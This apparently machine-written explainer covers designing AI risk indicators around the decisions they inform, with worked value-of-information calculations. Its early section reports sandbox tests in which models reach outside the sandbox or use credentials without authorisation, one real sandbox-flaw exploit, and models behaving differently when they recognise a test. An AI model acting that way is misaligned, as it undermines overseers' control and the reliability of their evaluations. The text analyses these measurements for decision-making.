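# Designing AI Risk Indicators Around the Decisions They Inform

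## AI risk indicators and the decisions they are meant to inform

An AI risk indicator is a measurement or forecast that people use to judge how large a risk from artificial intelligence is. It may describe a single system (for example, the share of test runs in which an AI program breaks a rule) or a wider trend (for example, the share of AI research that AI systems now do themselves). The companies that build the most capable models publish many of these figures with each release, and independent testers, research institutes and forecasting platforms produce others.

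AI risk indicators are meant to help people decide whether to release a model, what to require of its developer, and where to spend a research budget, but often they don't inform those decisions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, observe that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would affect the outcome. They give the example of an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. An official who learns that number still does not know whether anything the government could do would raise or lower it.

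### Basic terms

The *decision owner* is the person or body with the authority to make the decision that an indicator should inform. For a model release, this might be the executive who approves it. The engineers who ran the tests may understand the results better, but they are not the decision owner unless they can stop or delay the release.

A *capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause harm. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined how far Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and development without people. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adopts a definition under which an evaluation should also give early warning while a model is still approaching a dangerous ability. Indicators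 can also come from tests of what a model does when it has the opportunity, as opposed to what it is able to do.

A *forecast* is an estimate or probability for something that has not happened yet. In what Sarma and colleagues cite as the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047. The median estimate in a survey one year earlier was 2060.

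The word *threshold* has two meanings in this field. An action threshold is the probability of harm above which the cautious option has the lower expected loss. Someone who minds getting wet much more than carrying an umbrella will take one at a 20 percent chance of rain, so their action threshold is below 20 percent. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for new safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for biology.

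A *trigger* is a reading, fixed in advance, at which a stated action or review must follow, whereas a threshold only marks a level. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that government planners should revise any assumptions that rest on slow progress if AI systems come to automate more than 50 percent of AI research.

### Who makes the choices

AI companies, regulators and funders all own decisions that risk indicators could inform, and their options differ a good deal.

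A company decides what to release, to whom and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, went to all users, while organisations had to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic also had to decide how much Fable should refuse, and in early testing it recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests than with the previous version. Letting a dangerous request through may contribute to harm, but blocking an ordinary one takes a useful tool away from a researcher.

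Regulators decide what evidence to demand and whether to accept it. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, must therefore decide whether to accept a company's test results as sufficient or ask for more.

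*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank work that could make AI systems more secure, both by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance, while an open repository of security tools and guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness. A framework for managing the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) ranks tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. A foundation with a small grant to make would do well to start from the cost-effectiveness ranking, while the importance ranking is more useful to a government that can set national policy.

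### Three figures from one test

Recent test results illustrate the gap between measuring a risk and informing a decision. AI agents often work inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests what its models do when the sandbox has weaknesses and something outside it would help them finish an ordinary task. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5.

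Few decisions, if any, are likely to depend on the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent. Any company willing to release a model at 3.3 percent would release it at 3.1. The difference may also be due to chance. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, that Siren, Anthropic's sandbox test, has more than 1,700 scenarios. If each figure comes from about that many independent runs, the two models differ by three or four scenarios, and two identical models would differ by at least that much roughly three times in four.

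The drop from 39 percent to about 3 could inform two decisions. A business that lets agents work overnight near valuable credentials might reasonably leave the newer model unattended but require a check before each of the older model's actions. Anthropic could use the drop to decide whether to keep paying for the training behind it, although the cause is not settled. Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped develop Siren, told Wired that added training on staying within limits "could be a driving factor" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving*, 2026).

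Even this large difference matters less once other precautions are in place. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that simple measures at the time of use, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate at which models reach outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. 杨 reports that with three kinds of protection combined, the rate of serious misbehaviour fell to zero for five of the models tested and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. A business that will install all three anyway has little reason, on this ground, to prefer one model to another, so measuring how well the protections work is more useful to it than comparing models.

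The same test can also produce very different figures, all accurate, depending on what is counted. Siren separately measures how often a model tries to reach outside the sandbox, uses what is there, and uses it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. An engineer deciding how urgently to repair a leaky sandbox should look at the attempts, since each one is a chance for something to go wrong. Someone judging whether a model respects limits when it finds a gap needs the rate of unauthorised use.

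These percentages do not measure the chance of an accident in ordinary use. The testers built the scenarios to be tempting, and 杨 notes that Anthropic cautions against reading the results as real-world probabilities. The behaviour does occur outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic has reported that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident it rated low in severity. But one incident is not enough to estimate a rate, and a decision about release needs some estimate of how often such behaviour would lead to harm and how bad the harm would be.

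O'Rahilly and Kaviani explain that Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deployment to help "decide what to address". This ties the test to a decision, but more loosely than a trigger would, because it doesn't specify how high the rate would have to be for the company to delay a release.

### Why a good measurement may change nothing

An accurate indicator can still have no effect on decisions. Four common reasons are that nobody is responsible for the decision, no plausible reading would change it, the reading arrives too late, and the decision-maker does not trust or understand the reading.

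When a risk comes from a whole industry, the decisions about it often have no owner. For Sarma and colleagues, the indicator most relevant to sudden gains in ability is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates that AI is accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published test results. Anthropic can decide what this means for its own safeguards, but neither it nor any competitor can decide how fast the whole industry should move. Sarma and colleagues describe even sharing such figures as a collective action problem, because a company that publishes alone may attract regulators' attention or damage its reputation. A decision can also lack an owner within a single organisation. El Filali and Bedar argue that engineering teams should not be the only owners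 of evaluation, because the results bear on the organisation's decisions about whether to deploy a system, withdraw it or escalate a problem.

In other cases the owner exists but would do the same thing whatever the indicator showed. Sarma and colleagues advise that investment in innovation should continue regardless of when people expect highly capable AI to arrive. A more accurate arrival date would not help a funder who accepts that advice decide whether to keep investing, but it could help a ministry decide how soon to finish a contingency plan. An indicator's *decision value* is the expected gain from being able to choose differently after seeing it. This value depends on the particular choice, and it is zero if no reading would change that choice.

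Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether any reading of an indicator would have changed a decision. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the participants' work without the model. They estimated 15 working days for work done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, and thinks that most such judgements turn out well, but asked what higher number would have led to a different conclusion. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the indicator has yet to reach its trigger or has no trigger.

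Whether a warning is late depends on the *lead time*, the time needed to carry out an action after its trigger is reached. If a company needs three months to install stronger security, a warning one month ahead is too late, however accurate it is. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow to inform government decisions if AI systems with very large effects appear in the late 2020s. The same reading can reach one owner in time to act and another too late. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, and Anthropic, which supplied the access and reviewed the summary, saw them before the release. The public got them on the day of the release, 9 November, 47 days after METR made them. By then, regulators and customers who relied on the published summary could not have used it to argue for delaying the release.

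Finally, an owner may have the figure in time but not know how to interpret it. AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the transcripts showed signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 3.1 percent from the sandbox is too low as a guide to the model's conduct elsewhere if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too high if it behaves worse. O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest Claude models act more responsibly when they believe a situation is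 real. That is somewhat reassuring, but the remark is brief and the interview does not describe the experiments, so it is weak support for a decision about release.

Trust also depends on who produced the number. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the experts ranked specifications for that kind of testing second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for signs of influence. A funder may well decide that these steps are enough, but has to make that judgement before the ranking can affect a grant.

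By the end, a reader should be able to identify whose decision a proposed AI risk indicator informs and what the options are, estimate whether the information is worth collecting, and set a level at which the decision-maker must act. Sometimes the right conclusion will be to drop the indicator and measure something else.

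## Describing the decision before choosing a metric

The first step in designing an indicator is to write down the decision it should inform, before anyone proposes a measurement. A one-page record is enough to name the decision owner, the options, how long each option would take to put into effect, and the date by which the owner must choose. The record should also state whether the owner could reverse each option later, what the owner would do today with no new information, and the harm that could result from acting needlessly or from failing to act. "Acting" here means taking the cautious option, such as delaying a release or passing a rule.

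### Filling in the fields

A decision OpenAI faced in August 2026 illustrates most of these fields. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's increased concern to a security incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have a critical level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools.

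Such a decision may have several owners with different powers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The owner can also vary by jurisdiction, so a single model may need two records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law on advanced AI and gives the board of another, OpenAI Ireland, oversight of risk for EU purposes.

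Lead times can differ greatly between options. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the incident, but in mid-August it was still moving other work into more secure environments. An indicator that gives a few days' warning would leave enough time to pause work but not to move it.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it uses that computing power whether or not Astra turns out to be dangerous. If OpenAI failed to monitor a dangerous model, the model could do harm before anyone noticed. The action threshold depends on both the computing power wasted by monitoring a safe model and the harm from not monitoring a dangerous one, so the record needs at least a rough estimate of each.

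The entry for what the owner would do today, the default, is the baseline for judging any proposed indicator's decision value.

### Eight decisions and what would change them

Regulators often have to decide where to set a limit. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department prepared a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German AI news article, reports that chip suppliers will need an export licence if a foreign data centre offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Insiders expect the Chinese developer Moonshot to take 12 months or more between leading models, instead of six, if it loses all access to computing power abroad. That forecast helps the department decide whether to have a rule at all, but to choose between a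 limit of 750 chips and one of 1,500, it would need to know how much delay each limit would cause.

Funders also benefit from knowing how long a new test will stay useful before they decide how to structure a grant. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests of AI ability often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and they advise funders to support continuous testing instead of making single grants.

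The table lists eight decisions that companies, governments and funders face. Where a decision's owner has not publicly named the deciding quantity, the last column gives one inferred from the options.

| Owner and decision | Options | Quantity that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a new model | Use it freely, monitor its use, or pause | Chance of serious unauthorised action, and the share of such actions that monitoring catches |
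| OpenAI: public release of a hosted model | Approve, ask for more tests, or require stronger protections | Risk of severe harm that remains with safeguards in place |
| Z.ai: release of a model's weights | Publish, give access in stages, or withhold | Harm the model would add to what existing models allow, once users remove its safeguards |
| Anthropic: level of safeguards on a model | Block more requests or fewer | Dangerous requests stopped for each harmless request blocked |
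| US Commerce Department: scope of a chip export rule | A higher limit, a lower limit, or none | Delay to foreign developers at each limit |
| California and EU lawmakers: reporting duty for developers | Reports at fixed intervals, after major changes, or both | How much a model's risk changes between scheduled reports |
| National governments: support for workers whom AI displaces | Wait, prepare a support system, or start payments | Job losses and wage cuts due to AI |
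| Research funders: grants for testing AI | A single grant, continuing support, or none | Time before models master a new test |

### A complete record for releasing weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings.

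Z.ai later set out its general approach with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Their framework, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommends full release for models whose risk is broadly acceptable, restricted or staged release for riskier ones, and suspension for those that cross a red line. A record for GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement might have looked like this:

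| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Z.ai's leadership |
| Options | Publish the weights; let approved users download them; offer the model only on Z.ai's servers; limit access to security partners; suspend release |
| Date | 28 August 2026, two weeks after the announcement |
| Lead time | Publication: probably hours. Partner access: none, since it had begun. More tests and stronger safeguards: two weeks. Filtering hazardous material out of the original training data: probably months |
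| Reversibility | Publication is permanent. Z.ai could move from any other option to publication later |
| Cost of acting needlessly | Defenders, researchers and businesses go without a useful model that would have done little harm |
| Cost of failing to act | Attackers gain a stronger tool that Z.ai can neither monitor nor recall |
| With no new information | Publish on 28 August |

The lead times show that Z.ai could no longer choose to filter the model's training data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences for open models, because users cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never acquired. But Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it built the model on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. To filter the data, it would have had to train a new base model. Any indicator meant to inform that choice had to be available before the base model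 existed, so it could not have been a test of GLM-5.3.

Delaying GLM-5.3 and releasing it both have real downsides, which are hard to compare. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its security breach after leading American models declined because of their safeguards. Delaying GLM-5.3 could deprive other defenders of similar help, although partner access preserved some of the benefit. As for the risk of release, KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning security flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

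To estimate the added harm, Z.ai would also need to choose what to compare the model with. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 77.2. GLM-5.2 is the better baseline because its weights were already public. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Fable 5 would understate the added harm, because Anthropic can monitor Fable 5's users and block them. But a company that compares each release only with the one before could approve many releases that each add a little harm. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one, and recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend.

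Given the entry for the default, it is unclear what the two weeks of testing could have changed. Axios reports how long Z.ai planned to wait but does not report any test result that would have made it wait longer. The weights became public on 28 August. If Z.ai would have published them that day whatever the tests showed, the tests had no decision value for the release itself, though they could still have helped Z.ai decide which safeguards to strengthen.

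### Why irreversibility raises the value of early information

An owner can still use information that arrives after a choice if the choice is reversible, but needs it beforehand if the choice is permanent.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. A safe model would bring a benefit of 1 unit a month, a dangerous one would cause a net loss of 10 units a month, and people would use the model for 24 months. A one-month test would settle whether the model is dangerous.

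If the company hosts the model on its own servers, it can release now, run the test at the same time and withdraw the model if the result is bad. The first month of release is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 units on average. The company would lose that by waiting for the test, and from the second month on it would be in the same position either way, so it should release now.

If the company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them after a bad result. Publishing now is worth 24 × 0.45 = 10.8 units on average. Waiting a month, and then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth 23 × 0.95 = 21.85 units. Here, waiting gains the company about 11 units, although the model, the test and the odds are the same as before.

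Real cases are less clear-cut, because few tests are conclusive and withdrawing a hosted model does not undo attacks people have already carried out with it. But developers are familiar with this reasoning. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, and wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025)).

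Early information is worth less if similar weights are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of the larger version of that model, gpt-oss-120b, on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. Withholding the weights would therefore have kept little of this ability from anyone willing to download a competitor's model.

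### Choices that do not depend on AI timelines

Many indicators in this field are meant to show when AI systems will match or exceed people at most work, but some decisions do not depend on that date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are useful across a wide range of timelines from those that make sense only on some. They put a government's technical expertise, its ability to test AI systems, and safety research at AI companies in the first group. If a government should hire expert testers whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, it does not need a timeline indicator to make that decision.

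Policymakers who set strict safety requirements in the near term assume that powerful AI will arrive soon, while those who take a wait-and-see approach to jobs assume that it will not. An indicator of AI timelines could change either decision.

The sorting works better for deciding whether to do something than for deciding how much to do or how fast. The sorting also depends on lead time. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. A training programme that takes five years to produce expert testers is worth much less if the testers are needed in three. Before deciding that an action needs no timeline indicator, its owner should compare the action's lead time with the earliest plausible arrival date.

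Sometimes it helps to divide a decision in two. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for evidence of job losses before giving workers extra support, but that the systems to deliver it take years to build. Governments therefore have to decide now whether to build those systems, before next year's employment figures are available. They can still use those figures to decide later whether to start payments.

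### Helping owners say what they are deciding

Owners often find it hard to say what they are deciding. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025), a proposed framework for policymakers, notes that policymakers may be unsure exactly which problem an AI policy should address, as well as what AI will do. Companies can frame a choice too narrowly. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers are often deciding which form of access to offer, not whether to release the model at all. Interviews, lists of options and rehearsed scenarios can all help, but each reveals different information.

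An interview is the cheapest method and the best for learning about an owner's values and constraints. These matter because two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose differently, as Sarma and colleagues observe. Useful questions include "What would you do if you had to choose this afternoon?" and "What could you learn that would change your mind?" The main weakness of interviews is that people tend to discuss the options they already have in mind.

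A list of options can correct for this. Fourie arranges policy tools by type (information, rules, money and government organisations) and by how forceful they are. A regulator who asks "Should we regulate this?" would find voluntary transparency registers, certification schemes, compliance subsidies and binding laws listed together, and each requires different evidence. A regulator considering certification needs to know whether reliable tests exist, while one considering a subsidy needs to know whether cost keeps companies from complying. However, the list is illustrative and does not show which of these tools a regulator has the power to use.

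Fourie's wider process would help with that, since it begins with written terms of reference that set out authority, scope and deadlines, and ends with a formal record of the decision and any dissent. Participants also consider how an AI system could expand what people can do, which would help them estimate what would be lost by acting needlessly. Fourie expects the process to be time-consuming, and the paper doesn't test it on a real decision.

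In a rehearsed scenario, the owner responds to an invented event under a time limit. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build such scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. American officials could, for example, rehearse their response to a foreign company that plans to publish the weights of a powerful hacking model in two weeks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. If the next assessment took as long, officials would have to act without it. They might also find that they had no power to stop the release, and that their actual decision was which computer systems to protect first. To make that decision, they would need to know which widely used software the model can attack, and its overall score would be of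 little use.

Rehearsals take more time than the other methods, and the choice of event influences which decisions come up. For most decisions, an interview with a short list of options is probably enough. A rehearsal is more likely to be worth the extra time when the decision is permanent or several bodies must act together, because a missing power or a long lead time is then especially harmful to discover late.

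## Calculating what an indicator is worth to a decision

An owner who has written down the options and the rough cost of each mistake can estimate what an indicator would be worth before paying for it. This method is called value-of-information analysis and dates from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) aimed to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for practical sampling problems. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) argued that a measure of uncertainty alone cannot show how much the uncertainty matters to a decision, because it leaves out the consequences.

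Health economists have since developed the method furthest, using it to assess whether a health service should pay for more research before adopting a treatment. Two reports from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, give the standard guidance. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) introduces the method to people who adopt treatments or fund research, and *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues) explains how to compute its four main measures.

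Health agencies use the method less than this guidance might suggest. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) found it in only 25 of 203 assessments for England and Wales that included an economic model. *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis* (Grimm, Glynn and colleagues) compared Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway, and found that only the Netherlands required the method as of October 2024. The paper attributes this partly to agencies' attitudes and unfamiliarity with the method. But the arithmetic for a simple choice is short, and one invented example can show all of it.

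### The choice without a test

A company has finished training a model and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 500 units, while releasing a safe one would cause no loss. Holding the model back to add safeguards would prevent that loss, but would cause a loss of 30 units whether or not the model is dangerous.

The expected loss from releasing is 0.10 × 500 = 50, and the loss from holding is 30, so the company should hold. If *p* is the chance of danger, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *C* the cost of holding, the two options are equally good when *pL* = *C*. The action threshold is therefore

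*C* / *L* = 30 / 500 = 6 percent.

In general, the threshold is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the owner's loss from unnecessary caution and *b* is the owner's loss from failing to be cautious when it was necessary. In the example, *a* is 30 and *b* is 470, after subtracting the 30 the owner would still have lost by holding a dangerous model. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assigns losses to the umbrella decision of 50 for carrying one on a dry day and 100 for getting wet without one. The threshold is 50 / 150, or about 33 percent.

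### Perfect information

If an infallible test could show whether the model is dangerous, the company would hold a dangerous model and release a safe one. Its expected loss would be 0.10 × 30 = 3 instead of 30. The difference, 27, is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI):

EVPI = min(*C*, *pL*) − *pC* = 30 − 3 = 27.

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice today, and the second is the average loss if the company could choose after learning the truth. The whole gain of 27 comes from releasing safe models that the company would otherwise have held back. Learning that a model is dangerous gains the company nothing here, because it would have held the model anyway.

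No real test can be worth more than the EVPI, so the company can reject any test that costs more than 27 without asking how accurate it is.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy to cut traffic pollution that is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500 strokes. Suppose the current estimate is below 500, so the authority plans to do nothing. Learning that the true number is 400 would be worth nothing, because the plan would stay the same. Learning that it is 600 would lead the authority to adopt the policy, and would be worth the 100 strokes prevented above the threshold. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average of these gains across all possible true numbers, weighted by their probability.

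### Perfect information about one quantity

Most decisions involve several unknowns, and an owner can usually afford to investigate only some of them. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain:

EVPPI = expected loss from the best choice today − average expected loss if the owner could choose after learning that quantity.

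Suppose the loss of 500 is an average, and releasing a dangerous model is equally likely to cause a loss of 100 or 900. If the company learned that the figure was 100, releasing would have an expected loss of 10, so the company would release. If it learned that the figure was 900, releasing would have an expected loss of 90, so the company would hold the model and lose 30. The average loss would be 20 instead of 30, so learning the size of the harm is worth 10. Learning whether the model is dangerous is still worth 27.

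The loss from holding could also be uncertain. If it lies between 15 and 45, with an average of 30, a careful study to find the exact figure would be worth nothing to this decision, even though the range is wide, because even a loss of 45 is less than the expected loss of 50 from releasing.

Learning both the size of the harm and whether the model is dangerous is worth 27, not 37, the sum of their separate values, because once the company knows that the model is dangerous, it will hold whether the harm would have been 100 or 900.

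When many inputs are uncertain, the calculation needs a computer. Jackson and colleagues draw thousands of random sets of values for the uncertain inputs and run the decision model on each set. For each option, they then fit a curve showing how its net benefit depends on the quantity they might study. They use the curves to find which option would be best at each value of that quantity, and from this they calculate the average gain from knowing it.

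### An imperfect test

Real tests make mistakes. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe models that it clears. Consider a strong test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, applied to 1,000 models like the company's:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance of danger after this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
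| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47 percent |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4 percent |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10 percent |

A flagged model is well above the 6 percent threshold, so the company should hold it. A cleared model is below the threshold, so the company should release it. Holding 170 models costs 5,100, and releasing 20 dangerous ones costs 10,000. That comes to 15.1 per model, compared with 30 without the test, so the test is worth 14.9. Health economists call this the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI), and for a choice between two options it is

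EVSI = min(*C*, *pL*) − min(*P*₁*C*, *psL*) − min(*P*₂*C*, *p*(1 − *s*)*L*),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *P*₁ is the chance that the test flags the model and *P*₂ is the chance that it clears it. Each "min" stands for the better of holding and releasing.

A weak test, with a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 60 percent, would flag 410 of the 1,000 models and clear 590. The chance of danger would be 12.2 percent for a flagged model and 8.5 percent for a cleared one. Both are above 6 percent, so the company would hold every model, just as it would have done without the test, and the test's decision value is zero. Its belief-based value of information (the expected reduction in uncertainty, whether or not any choice changes) is still above zero, because the result changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous.

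An owner can check for this problem before calculating anything else. A clear result brings a model below the threshold only if that result is less than about 0.57 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The strong test easily meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, but the weak test doesn't, with a ratio of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

Several weak tests together can occasionally change a decision that none of them could change alone. If the company ran four weak tests with independent errors and all four cleared the model, the chance of danger would fall to 5.1 percent, and the company should release it. But all four tests would rarely clear the model, so the set would be worth only about 0.6.

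### Subtracting the cost

The last of the four measures, the *expected net benefit of sampling*, is EVSI minus the cost of the test. That cost should include staff time and computing power as well as any delay to the decision. If one run of the strong test costs 3 units, the company gains 11.9 on average by running it. It could also run the test more than once:

| Independent runs of the strong test | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
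|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 3 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 9 | 12.4 |

Two runs are best, because the third adds only 1.4 units of value and costs 3. The table assumes that errors are independent between runs, but two runs of the same test are likely to miss the same problems. A second run would therefore add less than the table shows, and the company might do better to spend the money on a different kind of test.

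Medical research shows the same pattern with real figures. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* (2026) examines preventive drugs for elderly stroke patients. Perfect information about all the inputs would be worth €8,959 per person, and about the most valuable single group of inputs, €3,353. The value of a new trial would rise from €1,697 to €7,549 per person as the trial grew, with each additional patient adding less than the one before. Researchers can use the same calculation to choose among possible studies, as *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (2025) does for 24 designs of a weight-maintenance trial.

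### How fine a scale to use

Two runs of the strong test can produce zero, one or two flags, and the corresponding chances of danger are 0.5, 16.5 and 87.7 percent. The company would hold the model after either one flag or two, so it would lose nothing if the testers reported only "no flags" or "at least one flag".

The same argument applies to any number of options. If each reading is labeled with the option the owner would choose after seeing it, and readings that share a label are merged, the owner will still make the same choices. A choice among *k* options therefore never needs more than *k* distinct readings. A company that can only release or hold a model needs two, and one that can also release it to selected partners needs at most three. A 100-point danger score doesn't improve either decision if the testers already know where to divide the scale.

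The argument assumes a single owner with one known decision. A theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s covers other cases. Merging readings is a form of *garbling*, or replacing a signal with a blurred version of itself. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that one signal is a garbled version of a second exactly when every rational decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses, would do at least as well with the second as with the first. Merging can therefore never help a rational user, and a merger that is harmless to one owner may hurt another.

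Suppose a second company is deciding whether to release the same model in a setting where releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of only 100. Holding the model back still means a loss of 30, so the company's action threshold is 30 percent, and it should release after one flag and hold after two. The full report of zero, one or two flags is worth 4.2 to this company. If the testers combine one and two flags into a single reading, which suits the first company, the report's value to the second company falls to 1.6. If they instead combine zero flags and one, which suits the second company, the report's value to the first company falls from 20.0 to 9.8. Reporting the three readings separately keeps the full value for both companies. In general, owners who face the same choice between two options but have different thresholds need at most one more reading than there are thresholds.

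Keeping detail also helps with future decisions. If safeguards become cheaper, the first company's threshold will change, and it can apply the new threshold to old results only if it kept the scores and not just a "pass". For cases where the losses are unknown, Guo and colleagues propose checking whether one signal is at least as good as another in every possible decision problem. They found that some AI models offer people more useful information than others of similar accuracy, whatever the decision. It is sensible to record the finest score the test supports and give each owner a version split at that owner's threshold.

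### How the answer moves with the inputs

The value of a test depends heavily on the starting belief and the size of the loss. The table shows how the results change for the strong test when the cost of holding is 30.

| Chance of danger | Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Action threshold | Choice without a test | EVPI | Value of the strong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 6% | Release | 4.7 | 0.8 |
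| 3% | 500 | 6% | Release | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 500 | 6% | Hold | 27 | 14.9 |
| 20% | 500 | 6% | Hold | 24 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 500 | 6% | Hold | 21 | 0 |
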